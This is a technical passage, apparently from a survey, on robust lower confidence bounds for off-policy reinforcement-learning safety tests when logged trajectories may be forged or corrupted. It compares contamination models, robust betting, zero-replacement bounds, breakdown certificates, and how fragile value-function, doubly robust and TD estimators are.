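These experiments favor the median in two ways that a safety test can't rely on. The added noise is symmetric, so the median has little or no bias, whereas weighted returns are strongly skewed. The two Cartpole policies are also very similar. Since the logging policy follows the trained one 95% of the time, no ratio between their action probabilities can exceed $1/0.95$, or about 1.05, compared with 1.6 in the running example. The results show that medians can handle noisy rewards, but they are little evidence that medians can handle long-tailed weights or forged trajectories.

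### Newer applications to importance weights

One version of ROAM does use importance weights. It estimates a weight for each pair of state and action, multiplies it by the reward, averages within blocks and takes the median. Zhu and colleagues prove that its error is at most of order

$$\|R\|_{1+a}\left[\|\hat\omega-\omega\|_\infty+\|\omega\|_\infty\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{a/(1+a)}\right],$$

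where $\|R\|_{1+a}$ measures the size of the rewards, $\omega$ is the true weight, $\hat\omega$ is its estimate, and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value. In Cartpole, this version generally did better than one using a truncated mean. But the median doesn't remove the dependence on the largest weight, and it can't correct a mistake in the estimated weights that affects every block. The theorem also assumes that all the records are independent and uncorrupted.

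*Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation (2024)* uses the median earlier, when estimating the importance weights. Its algorithm repeats the estimation several times and keeps the solution with the median loss. This turns a guarantee about the average error into one that holds with high probability, and the number of repetitions grows only with $\ln(1/\delta)$. Taking the median guards against an unlucky run of the algorithm, so the guarantee doesn't cover corrupted trajectories.

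Behnamnia and colleagues object to median-of-means in off-policy learning because it takes extra computation and introduces discontinuities that can prevent gradient-based learning. These objections matter little for a safety test, which evaluates one fixed policy and needs only a few block averages.

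## Lower bounds that stay valid when some trajectories are corrupted

The trimmed mean gives a sensible estimate from a log with 15 forged trajectories, but a safety test needs a lower bound that still holds with probability $1-\delta$. We can get one either by subtracting a small allowance for possible corruption for every trajectory, or by lowering the values in the data before computing an ordinary bound. Both methods need a limit on how much of the log may be corrupt.

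### Random contamination and chosen replacements

In 1964 Peter Huber described contamination as a matter of chance. Each value comes from the clean distribution $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise from some other distribution $Q$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q.$$

The model assumes nothing about $Q$, which might produce only successes with ten A's. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a log of 1,500 trajectories contains 15 corrupted ones on average, but about one log in 20 contains 22 or more. A broader version of the model allows any distribution within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of $P$, so no event's probability can change by more than $\varepsilon$. Corruption can then make some kinds of record rarer as well as add new ones.

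In the stricter replacement model, an adversary reads the finished log and then overwrites up to $\varepsilon n$ trajectories of its choice. The attacker in Ozisik and Thomas's model also reads the whole log but can only add trajectories to it.

Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, relate the two models. An interval that stays valid when a share $2\varepsilon$ of the data is replaced also stays valid under random contamination at rate $\varepsilon$, if one adds $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ to its error probability. For 1,500 trajectories and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this adds 0.74, which makes the result useless here. Directly calculating the chance of more than 30 corrupted trajectories gives an addition of only about 0.0002. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a result in the other direction for telling two known distributions apart.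 A clipped test built for random contamination at rate $2\varepsilon$ still works, with a similar amount of data, against an adversary who sees the data and corrupts a share $\varepsilon$.

### A confidence sequence with a fee for corruption

Wang and Ramdas construct a *confidence sequence*, which has one interval for each sample size. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all of the intervals contain the true mean, so an analyst can check the result after every new trajectory and stop at any time. An ordinary 95% bound doesn't allow this, because each extra check is another chance of error.

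Their construction assumes a known limit $\sigma^2$ on the variance of the clean values. For a safety test only the lower end matters, and it takes five steps:

1. Choose a bounded influence function. Theirs is a relative of Catoni's:

$$\phi(x)=\begin{cases}\ln 2, & x\ge 1,\\ -\ln(1-x+x^2/2), & 0\le x<1,\\ \ln(1+x+x^2/2), & -1\le x<0,\\ -\ln 2, & x<-1.\end{cases}$$

2. For a candidate mean $m$ and a fixed $\lambda>0$, turn each value into a factor $e^{\phi(\lambda(X_i-m))}$. This factor always lies between 1/2 and 2, so one trajectory can at most double the evidence against $m$, however large its weight.

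3. Bound the factor's average on clean data. When $m$ is the true mean, the inequality $\phi(x)\le\ln(1+x+x^2/2)$ limits it to $1+\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$.

4. Add the fee for corruption. Changing a distribution by a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ can change the average of a quantity between 1/2 and 2 by at most $1.5\varepsilon$. Dividing each factor by its largest possible average gives

$$M_n(m)=\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{e^{\phi(\lambda(X_i-m))}}{1+\lambda^2\sigma^2/2+1.5\varepsilon}.$$

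At the true mean, $M_n$ starts at 1 and is a supermartingale, meaning its expected next value is never above its current one.

5. Apply Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. The lower bound is the value of $m$ at which $M_n(m)=1/\delta$, because all smaller values of $m$ have too much evidence against them.

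Ville's inequality extends Markov's inequality to all sample sizes at once. The proof of the logarithmic smoothing bound applied Markov's inequality to a product of the same kind, so the bound also holds at all sample sizes at once, with the same formula.

On clean data, $\lambda$ usually shrinks as the sample grows. With corrupted data, that would make the interval widen without limit, because the penalty of $1.5\varepsilon$ per trajectory stays the same while the evidence from each trajectory shrinks. Wang and Ramdas therefore keep $\lambda$ constant at $0.5\sqrt\varepsilon/\sigma$. They ran a simulation on normal data with a variance of 9, where each value had a 1/9 chance of being replaced by a draw from an extremely heavy-tailed distribution. Their intervals always covered the true mean, while those of a standard non-robust method didn't.

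With enough data, the interval's width is at most $28\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ with high probability. An interval based on the trimmed mean with sample splitting is at least $136\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ wide. The constant 28 comes from the proof and isn't used to construct the interval, so the actual intervals are usually narrower.

With this method, the test still rejects every policy in the running example. The two policies imply a variance limit of 21.6 for the weighted returns. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the recommended $\lambda$, even a policy that always succeeds typically gets a lower bound of about −0.7. The best $\lambda$ for this example raises the bound only to about −0.02.

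The guarantee allows each trajectory's distribution to differ and to depend on the past, as long as it stays within $\varepsilon$ of the clean one. But it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses when to insert forged trajectories. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proves this for win/loss data. When the attacker inserts a forged win, the probability of a win at that step is 1, so allowing even one forgery would require an $\varepsilon$ of at least 1/2, and no test has any power at that level. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) extends the approach of Wang and Ramdas to a wider class of tests, but it also fixes an $\varepsilon$ that applies at every step.

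### The limit that no method can beat

Some of the loss is unavoidable. Wang and Ramdas prove that any interval valid for all distributions with variance up to $\sigma^2$, under contamination at rate $\varepsilon$, must sometimes be at least $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ wide, however much data there is. The proof compares a distribution that always gives 0 with one that gives 0 with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ with probability $\varepsilon$. The second distribution has mean $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ and variance below $\sigma^2$. Clean data from it can look the same as data from the first with a share $\varepsilon$ of contamination, so a valid interval has to contain both means.

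Both distributions are non-negative, so the argument applies directly to a safety test. A valid lower bound can't exceed 0 on such data, even if the data are clean and the true mean is $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$.

For the bad policy in the running example, $\sigma$ is about 1.8, and a 1% contamination rate gives a limit of about 0.18, more than half the threshold of 0.30. If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most 21.6, the limit is 0.46. In the 20-step version it is about 2.2, more than the whole range of possible performance. Long-tailed weights raise $\sigma$, so protecting a test against corruption also requires controlling the weights.

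A policy that succeeds only with nine or ten A's has a value of 0.376, but only 1.07% of the logged trajectories have that many. Its clean log therefore looks the same as a log from a policy that always fails in which 1.07% of the records are forged.

Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, find a similar difficulty in clean data, using an example in which a rare component of the population carries most of the variance. With 200 values and $\delta=0.05$, about three values come from this component. These values may look like outliers, but removing them changes the mean one is trying to estimate.

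Hammouda and colleagues also cite a 1956 result that no method can give finite confidence intervals with guaranteed coverage for every distribution of finite variance. Such a guarantee requires a limit on the variance or some other restriction. This is less of an obstacle for a safety test, which needs only a lower bound and uses non-negative data. Zero is therefore always a valid lower bound, and logarithmic smoothing improves on it without requiring a variance limit.

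### Betting on clipped returns

Wang and Ramdas give a second method, for values between 0 and 1, with a much smaller fee. It multiplies the terms

$$1+\lambda(X_i-m)-\varepsilon\lambda,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le\frac1{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The product can be read as the wealth of a gambler who bets that the mean is above $m$. Contamination can raise the mean of such values by at most $\varepsilon$, and the last term subtracts this amount. When $m$ is the true mean, the wealth is again a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality gives a lower bound on the mean.

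To use the method in a safety test, an analyst can clip the weighted returns at a fixed $c$ and divide them by $c$. Clipping doesn't increase the distance between the clean and the contaminated distribution. Multiplying by $c$ again restores the original scale, where the correction for corruption is $\varepsilon c$. With $c=6.9$, the weight of a trajectory with eight A's, and a contamination rate of 1%, the correction is 0.07.

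This makes a usable test. If success doesn't depend on the actions, a policy has to succeed about 64% of the time to pass on a typical clean log. The guarantee covers errors that occur at random at a steady rate of up to 1%, but not an attacker who chooses when to corrupt the data.

### Replacing the largest values by zero

A simple argument covers the attacker too. Suppose a log of $n$ weighted returns contains at most $k$ corrupted values. Sort the recorded values from largest to smallest, $y_{(1)}\ge\ldots\ge y_{(n)}$, and do the same with the values a clean log would have contained, $x_{(1)}\ge\ldots\ge x_{(n)}$. Among the $j+k$ largest recorded values, at least $j$ are genuine, and none of these is smaller than $y_{(j+k)}$. The clean log therefore has at least $j$ values of that size or more, which means that

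$$y_{(j+k)}\le x_{(j)}.$$

Suppose we replace the $k$ largest recorded values with zeros. The $j$-th largest value is then $y_{(j+k)}$, and the last $k$ ranks are zeros. Since weighted returns are never negative, each value in the altered log is at most the value of the same rank in the clean log.

Let $L$ be a lower bound that depends only on the sorted values and never falls when one of them rises. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

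$$L(\text{altered log})\le L(\text{clean log})\le J(\pi_e).$$

The bound from the altered log is therefore valid at the original $\delta$, even if the attacker reads everything first and invents arbitrary values, including impossible ones. The argument also covers added trajectories, because we can treat each one as a replacement for a clean trajectory that nobody collected.

Hoeffding's bound with a fixed clipping limit, Anderson's bound, logarithmic smoothing with a fixed $\lambda$, and betting with a fixed $\lambda$ all meet the condition. Bounds that use the sample variance, including the truncated bound of Thomas and colleagues, fail it because replacing a large value by zero can shrink the variance enough to raise the bound, as removing one did in the earlier t-test example.

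This argument is a deduction, since no published version for safety tests seems to exist. The closest result is from econometrics. In 1995 Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski derived the tightest possible limits on a mean when the probability of an erroneous record is at most a known number, and *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) restates their result. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that they treated errors that are independent of the true values separately from errors that aren't. In the second case one also needs to know the range of the true values, which for weighted returns starts at zero. Their result applies to whole populations, whereas the argument above applies to a finite log and a confidence bound.

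Replacing the largest weighted returns can lower the estimate substantially. For a policy that always succeeds, the 15 largest of 1,500 make up about 36% of the total. For the good policy, the share is about 47%, because fewer successes contribute to the estimate. Clipping first reduces the effect of each replacement. With a limit of 6.9, replacing 15 values lowers the average by at most 0.07.

The next table compares the tests on the running example. The first column of figures gives the success rate a policy needs to pass in a typical clean log. The second gives how many forged successes with ten A's are enough to make the bad policy pass in a typical log.

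| Lower bound | Success rate needed | Forged trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic smoothing, $\lambda=0.026$, no protection | 44% | 6 |
| The same, 15 largest values set to zero | 66% | 21 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, $\lambda=0.07$, clipped at 6.9, 15 set to zero | 62% | 70 |
| Robust betting, clipped at 6.9, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 64% | 72 |
| Hoeffding, clipped at 6.9, 15 set to zero | 84% | 101 |

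Without clipping, the protection fails soon after the number of forged trajectories exceeds the budget. The first 15 have almost no effect, but six more are enough to overcome the protection. Clipping keeps the effect of the later ones small too.

The 84% for Hoeffding's bound matches the figure for Panacea with $\alpha=0.07$, because raising the threshold by 0.07 has the same effect as replacing 15 clipped values. The improvement to 62% comes from logarithmic smoothing, which Panacea's formulas don't cover.

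More data would lower the required success rate further, but if 1% of the log may be corrupt however large it gets, the rate can't fall below about 53%, the same floor as for Panacea. No valid test can have a lower floor when an attacker chooses the replacements, because the attacker can again make one policy's log look like another's. Suppose a policy matches the good one, except that it fails in the 1% of cases where the good policy's successes have the largest weights. This policy is worth only 0.21, but an attacker can turn those failures into successes, so a test that rejects it must also reject the good one, even with unlimited data.

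### When nobody knows the corrupted share

The bounds so far allow for the maximum corruption the analyst assumes, so they are loose even when the log is clean. Ideally, a bound would tighten automatically on clean data. Some estimators adapt similarly. The median, for example, can be computed without knowing $\varepsilon$ and is more accurate when there is less contamination. Wang and Ramdas left open whether confidence intervals can also adapt to an unknown $\varepsilon$.

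Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, answered the question for normal data with a variance of 1. If $\varepsilon$ is known, the shortest possible interval has a length of order $1/\sqrt n+\varepsilon$. If the analyst knows only that $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.05, the order becomes

$$\frac1{\sqrt{\ln n}}+\frac1{\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}}.$$

When the data are clean, the second term vanishes but the first remains. For 10,000 values, $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$ is 0.33, while $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01, leaving out constants. Allowing for possible contamination therefore makes the interval much longer, even when there is none.

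This happens because contamination can hide a shift in the mean. Suppose 95% of the data comes from a normal distribution centered slightly above 0. The other 5% can be chosen so that the mixture looks like a normal distribution centered at 0, except far out in the upper tail, where the shifted distribution alone produces more values than that. The shift can be detected only from values in that region, and the largest of $n$ normal values grows only like $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

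In practice, an analyst is better off assuming a limit on the contaminated fraction $\varepsilon$. With the published constants, Luo and Gao's adaptive interval would be about 1.2 long on 10,000 clean values, while an interval around the median that assumes 5% contamination would be about 0.33 long. The adaptive interval would need more than $10^{40}$ values to become the shorter one. Luo and Gao also show that if $\varepsilon$ can't exceed about $1/\sqrt n$, which is 2.6% for 1,500 values, not knowing it lengthens the interval by at most a constant factor.

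The result depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. For the Laplace distribution, whose tails are heavier than the normal distribution's, a shift of 0.05 cannot be detected, however much data is collected, if up to 5% of the data may be contaminated. The same happens with Student's $t$ distributions, and even with normal data if corruption can remove values as well as add them. But for some bounded distributions, the interval shrinks at a polynomial rate.

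Weighted returns are closer to the setting of *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025). Suppose 10% of the values in a long series of zeros and ones are ones. The true rate might be 0.1, or it might be 0 with 10% of the data corrupted. An interval that contains both rates must be at least 0.1 long, whatever the sample size.

The problem is milder near the ends of the range. If up to 5% of the data may be contaminated and 80% of a very long series are ones, the true rate is at least 0.79, because added records can't remove the failures in the clean data. So if all importance weights were close to 1, contamination would reduce the lower bound very little for a policy that nearly always succeeds.

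Large weights remove this advantage. An analyst who can't exclude 1.07% contamination must give a lower bound of 0 to the policy that succeeds only with nine or ten A's, even if the log is clean. The logarithmic rate for normal data therefore doesn't apply to weighted returns, but the negative conclusion does, so the bound must allow for the largest contamination that the analyst considers possible.

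Where the corruption enters also matters. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, study samples that are wrong at the source but pass through the same measuring instrument as the rest. For example, a few cells of the wrong type might get into a sequencing experiment that measures every cell properly. The measurement noise blurs the false values, which limits the patterns they can produce in the data. With a known noise level and clean data, the confidence interval's length is of order $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 when $n$ is 10,000.

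Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, study a regression in which only the noise in the outcomes is corrupted, independently of the explanatory variables. Not knowing $\varepsilon$ then lengthens their confidence interval by at most a constant factor. Random recording errors did little harm in the running example for a loosely related reason, but a safety test can rely on this only if there is evidence that the errors are unrelated to the recorded actions.

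*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the normal case to means with many components. The best possible size of the confidence set shrinks at a similar logarithmic rate, and the paper gives evidence that no efficient algorithm in a broad class can reach it. A test of a single performance figure avoids this computational problem, but its confidence interval still shrinks only at the logarithmic rate.

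### Where a defensible budget can come from

Every test in the table depends on a number that someone has to justify. An alternative is to report how many records could be corrupted with the conclusion still holding, which econometricians call a breakdown point. According to *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017), Horowitz and Manski gave the first formal definition, and later work extended it to any claim about the quantity of interest.

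Khosravi and Huo do this for public rankings of AI models, where users compare two anonymous answers and vote. Their method bets on one model and measures the evidence by the logarithm of the resulting wealth. It subtracts the evidence that a test on genuine votes would need, then divides the rest by the most that one corrupted vote can contribute, and reports the result as a number of votes. The method guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times at once, the claim is correct or more than the reported number of votes were corrupt.

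Changing a vote shifts the evidence about twice as much as forging one, because it removes evidence from one side and adds it to the other. Khosravi and Huo prove that a certificate computed for forged votes fails against an attacker who flips votes after seeing them. When they replayed 1.8 million votes from the ranking site Chatbot Arena, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to make standard confidence intervals certify a false order. Under their method, the order of clearly separated models withstood about 2,000 forged votes.

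The replacement argument gives a similar certificate for a safety test. The analyst replaces values with zero one at a time, starting with the largest, and reports the largest number of replacements $k$ at which the policy still passes. Trying many values of $k$ doesn't require a stricter $\delta$. If the clean log's bound is valid, so is the bound after as many replacements as there are corrupted trajectories, and a bad policy will have failed by that point.

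With logarithmic smoothing at $\lambda=0.07$ and clipping at 6.9, a policy that always succeeds typically still passes the safety test with up to 77 corrupted trajectories, and one that succeeds 80% of the time passes with up to 44. The good policy gets no certificate because it fails the test even with no corrupted trajectories ($k=0$).

Someone still has to decide whether 44 is enough, but that is a more concrete question than choosing $\varepsilon$ in advance. A hospital can compare 44 with the number of trajectories that one insulin pump, one ward or one data-entry clerk contributes. The conclusion holds despite the failure of any single source if the largest supplied 30 trajectories, but not if each ward supplied 200.

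An audit can also supply a budget. Suppose a hospital picks 300 of the 1,500 trajectories at random, compares them with the original paper records and finds no errors. If 17 or more trajectories in the log were corrupt, the chance of missing all of them would be at most about $0.8^{17}$, or 2.3%. The analyst can then use a budget of 16 and compute the lower bound at $\delta=0.025$, which keeps the total error probability below 5%. This works only if the paper records are correct and whoever corrupted the log couldn't predict which trajectories the hospital would pick.

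Expert review of the most influential records can also help. Setting a doubtful record's weighted return to zero never raises a bound that meets the condition above, but deleting or correcting the record can. If a reviewer zeroes a genuine success by mistake, the test becomes more conservative but stays valid. Forgeries that the reviewer misses still count toward $k$.

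## Estimators that avoid whole-trajectory weights

Clipping, shrinkage and robust means limit the effect of extreme values after the ratios have been multiplied into one weight per trajectory. Other estimators avoid this product, or rely on it less, by using the recorded states to estimate the evaluation policy's return. Corrupted records can still distort their estimates, though in different ways, and few come with a lower confidence bound.

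### Fitted value functions

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates the evaluation policy's Q-function, the expected future reward for each action in each state, through a series of regressions. It starts with an arbitrary function $f_0$ and repeatedly computes

$$f_k = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\big(f(s,a)-r-\gamma f_{k-1}(s',\pi_e)\big)^2.$$

The sum runs over all logged transitions, $\mathcal F$ is the set of functions the regression can choose from, and $f(s',\pi_e)$ is the average of $f$ over the actions of $\pi_e$ in the next state. Each round carries the recorded rewards one step further back. The estimate of $J(\pi_e)$ is the average of the last function over the starting states and the evaluation policy's actions.

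In the running example, the chance of success depends on the number of A's, so the state has to include the step and the count of A's so far. The method then amounts to finding the success rate in the log for each number of A's and averaging these rates, weighted by how often the evaluation policy produces each number. If the log's only trajectory with ten A's is a failure, adding a forged success raises the success rate for ten A's from 0 to 0.5 and the estimate by 0.054, about as much as under WIS. But the evaluation policy takes ten A's only 10.7% of the time, so no number of such forgeries can raise the estimate by more than 0.107. Raising it from 0.20 to 0.30 takes about six forged successes, some with nine A's and some with ten, whereas two are enough to raise the WIS estimate that far.

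This advantage depends on describing the state correctly. If the analyst records the step but not the count, the bad policy's estimate is about 0.29 instead of 0.20, and more data doesn't fix the error. IS and WIS don't have this problem because they use the states only to look up action probabilities.

The regressions must also be able to represent their targets. Jiang and Xie describe a result from 1996 in which fitted Q-evaluation diverges even with unlimited data and a set $\mathcal F$ that contains the correct Q-function. The usual remedy is to assume *Bellman completeness*, which means that applying the exact update once to any function in $\mathcal F$ gives another function in $\mathcal F$. This is hard to ensure because adding functions to $\mathcal F$ can break the condition as well as repair it.

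Bellman residual minimization looks for the Q-function directly. The correct one satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma Q(s',\pi_e)\mid s,a\big],$$

so the method minimizes the squared difference between the two sides. The obvious estimate of this difference also includes the random variation of the next state, which depends on the candidate function and so distorts the choice. A simulator could remove the distortion by drawing two independent next states, but a log contains only one. A common fix fits a second regression to the same targets and subtracts its error. A false next state in the log then affects both regressions.

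With Bellman completeness and clean, independent transitions, Jiang and Xie show that the error of this method is at most of order

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return and $C_\pi$ is the largest ratio between how often the evaluation policy visits a state and action and how often they appear in the log. For IS, the corresponding factor is the per-step ratio raised to the power of the number of steps. The improvement can be very large, but the formula leaves out constants, $C_\pi$ depends on the unknown environment, and the data can't confirm completeness. It therefore doesn't give a lower confidence bound that a safety test could use, even before anyone corrupts the log.

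### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimator starts with the value model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct its errors:

$$\mathrm{DR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[v(S_0^i)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\rho_t^i\big(R_t^i+\gamma v(S_{t+1}^i)-q(S_t^i,A_t^i)\big)\right].$$

Here $q$ is the estimated Q-function, $v$ is its average over the evaluation policy's actions, and $\rho_t$ is the product of the ratios up to step $t$. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are right. "Robust" refers to this protection against modelling mistakes, not to protection against corrupted data.

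Suppose the model in the running example predicts 0.2 in every state. All the corrections before the last step are then zero. A forged success with ten A's contributes

$$0.2+110\times(1-0.2)\approx 88,$$

compared with 110 under plain IS. It raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.26 instead of 0.27. A failure with ten A's, which contributes nothing under IS, now contributes about −22.

The values therefore still span a range of 110, so Hoeffding's margin stays at 3.47. The variance falls only from about 3.3 to 2.8, because nearly all of it comes from the randomness of success and failure, which the model can't predict. Jiang and Xie make the more general point that doubly robust estimators still need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The variance falls more when outcomes are predictable. For a policy that always succeeds, a model that predicts 1 makes every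 clean trajectory contribute exactly 1, but a single forged failure then contributes −109.

A weighted version divides each step's corrections by the sum of the weights at that step. With the constant model, this gives exactly the WIS estimate. If the analyst uses the shortcut bound, three forged trajectories are again enough for the bad policy to pass.

On clean data, an analyst can get a valid lower bound from the unweighted version by fitting the model to separate trajectories and applying Hoeffding's inequality to the rest. Making that bound resistant to corruption is harder. Clipping is safe for IS because weighted returns are never negative, but doubly robust corrections can be negative, and clipping those can raise the estimate. With the weights clipped at 6.9 and a model that predicts 0.2, the bad policy's expected estimate is 0.21. If the model predicts success everywhere, the expected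 estimate is about 0.46, above the threshold of 0.30, because clipping removes most of the correction for the model's overestimate. Corrupted training data could produce such a model even if every trajectory used for the bound were genuine.

### Weights on state-action visits

Marginal importance sampling weights each reward by how much more often the evaluation policy visits that state and action than the behavior policy does. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, give the estimator as

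$$\hat J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\hat w(S_t^i,A_t^i)\,R_t^i,\qquad w(s,a)=\frac{d^{\pi_e}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_b}(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of visits that policy $\pi$ makes to state $s$ and action $a$, with later visits discounted.

This works very well in a variant of the running example in which only the last action matters. If a trajectory succeeds 13% of the time after a final A and 47% after a final B, the two policies are still worth 0.20 and 0.30. The weight is then 1.6 for a final A and 0.4 for a final B. The mean squared weight falls from 21.6 to 1.36, and the effective sample size rises from 69 to about 1,100. Hoeffding's margin is only 0.05. A policy worth 0.35 passes in a typical clean log, and an attacker needs about 178 forged successes to get the bad policy accepted. No test based on whole-trajectory weights both passes a policy worth so little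 and requires so many forged successes to defeat.

In the original example, however, success depends on the total number of A's, so the state has to include that count. The weight of a final state with ten A's is again 110, and the estimator has no advantage. If the analyst leaves the count out to keep the weights small, the bad policy's expected estimate is 0.29, as with fitted values, and the lower bound is 0.24, above the policy's true value of 0.20. The policy still fails the safety test, but the bound is wrong in most logs, and 72 forged successes are enough for the policy to pass.

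In most problems, the analyst has to estimate the visit frequencies, and corrupted records can distort these estimates too. Li and colleagues estimate the environment's behavior by counting transitions. If a state and action appear together only once in the log, adding one false record for that pair sends half of its estimated transitions to the wrong next state and distorts the weights of the states that follow. When the weights are estimated, the Hoeffding calculation above is no longer a proven bound.

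They mainly address gaps in the logs' coverage, which more of the same logs can't fill. They run a limited number of extra trials with a policy designed to visit those gaps. This improved the estimates in simulations and in a driving study with real logs, but it requires that the trials can be run safely. Their guarantees concern estimation error when both the logs and the trials are genuine.

### Small changes to the recorded states

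Lobo and colleagues tested how far deliberately chosen changes to logged data could shift the results of five estimators. They used simulated data on cancer and HIV treatment, a grid-world, Cartpole and the mountain car. The evaluation policy was deterministic, and the behavior policy took the same action at least 90% of the time. They changed only the recorded states and limited the size of each change. Altering 3–5% of the states produced errors of more than 340% in the HIV problem and 100% in the mountain car.

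The next table gives their 95% intervals for the typical error, averaged over the middle half of ten runs. Per-decision WIS divides the weighted rewards at each step by the sum of the weights up to that step.

| Data | Bellman residual | Per-decision IS | Weighted doubly robust | WIS | Per-decision WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.9–1.0% | 9–11% | 3.4–3.7% | 0.7% | 0.5–0.6% |
| HIV | 343–441% | 1.4–2.4% | 140–893% | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
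| Grid-world | 95–98% | 97–98% | 26–27% | 0% | 0% |
| Cartpole | 0% | 4.5–41 billion % | 0% | 0.02–0.05% | 0% |
| Mountain car | 0.05–0.07% | 98–100% | 0.02–0.03% | 100% | 47–99% |

Lobo and colleagues conclude that Bellman residual minimization, per-decision IS and weighted doubly robust estimation are generally the most fragile, and that WIS and per-decision WIS are more robust. Mountain car is a clear exception, where WIS has an error of 100% and the doubly robust estimate hardly changes. It is also unclear how much of the data they changed. The table's caption gives the share as 1.0, which could mean 1% or 100%, and neither matches the 3–5% in the paper's introduction.

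The enormous Cartpole errors probably come from how the weights were computed. Lobo and colleagues estimated the behavior policy's probabilities from the log, so a changed state can change the estimated probability of the recorded action. The correct ratios in Cartpole are at most about 1.05 per step, but the estimated probabilities could fall as low as 0.01, which allows a ratio of 100. Four such steps multiply a weight by 100 million. In doubly robust estimation, the same false state can affect both the weights and the value model.

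WIS did well in most of these experiments, although a single added trajectory defeated it in Ozisik and Thomas's experiments. The two results are compatible because the studies allow different changes. Ozisik and Thomas add a complete trajectory with a perfect return and the largest possible weight. Lobo and colleagues don't change the returns or the number of trajectories, so WIS remains a weighted average of genuine returns. If those returns are similar, changing the weights can't move the average far. Errors that multiply every weight by the same factor also cancel. For example, if every recorded behavior probability in the running example were 20% too low, each weight would be 9.3 times too large. The IS estimate would rise from 0.20 to 1.86, while the WIS estimate would stay the same.

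So the better estimator depends on what can go wrong with the data. WIS is a reasonable choice if the sensors are slightly inaccurate but the outcomes are reliable, and a poor one if someone can insert records. Lobo and colleagues measured errors in estimates, not how often a safety test accepts a bad policy. An error of 30% might not change the test's result for a policy far below the threshold, but a much smaller error could change it for a policy near the threshold.

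Lobo and colleagues found that random changes of the same size had no significant effect, which agrees with the small effect of random recording errors in the running example. But in the cancer and HIV problems, changing randomly chosen records in the most harmful direction did nearly as much damage as changing the most influential records that way. They suggest that the records in those problems have similar influence. If so, asking an expert to check only the few most influential records would offer little protection.

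### Robust temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning estimates values while a policy runs. After each step, it moves the value of the current state a little toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, study what happens when each reward has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being replaced by an arbitrary number. They prove that the ordinary algorithm then converges to

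$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\theta^*+\varepsilon\,\theta_C,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the correct solution and $\theta_C$ is the solution for the false rewards. If these can be arbitrarily large, an attacker can make the algorithm converge to any value at all, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

The danger is much smaller when rewards have known limits and the analyst discards any rewards outside them. With a separate value for each state and returns between 0 and 1, the shift under the formula is at most $\varepsilon$, or 0.01 when 1% of the rewards are false. This assumes that errors are equally likely in every state, so an attacker can't concentrate them where they do the most harm.

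Maity and Mitra's algorithm, Robust-TD, replaces the latest reward in each update with an estimate based on the whole history. It keeps only records far enough apart in time to be nearly independent and combines them by median-of-means. If the result is implausibly large, the algorithm sets it to zero. After $T$ steps, the expected squared error is at most of order

$$\frac{\tau\sigma^2G}{T}+\varepsilon\sigma_1^2G,\qquad G=\frac{m}{\omega^2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

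up to logarithmic factors. Here $\tau$ measures how long the process takes to forget its starting point, $m$ is the number of features that describe a state, and $\sigma$ and $\sigma_1$ reflect the size of the values and rewards. If each state has its own feature, $\omega$ is the share of time spent in the least visited state.

The second term doesn't shrink with more data. Maity and Mitra prove that some error of this kind is unavoidable, but they don't prove that it must depend so strongly on $\omega$. If the rarest state is visited 1% of the time, $1/\omega^2$ is 10,000, and with $\varepsilon=0.01$ the second term is at least 100 times $m\sigma_1^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, before any constant. A guarantee this loose gives no information about returns between 0 and 1.

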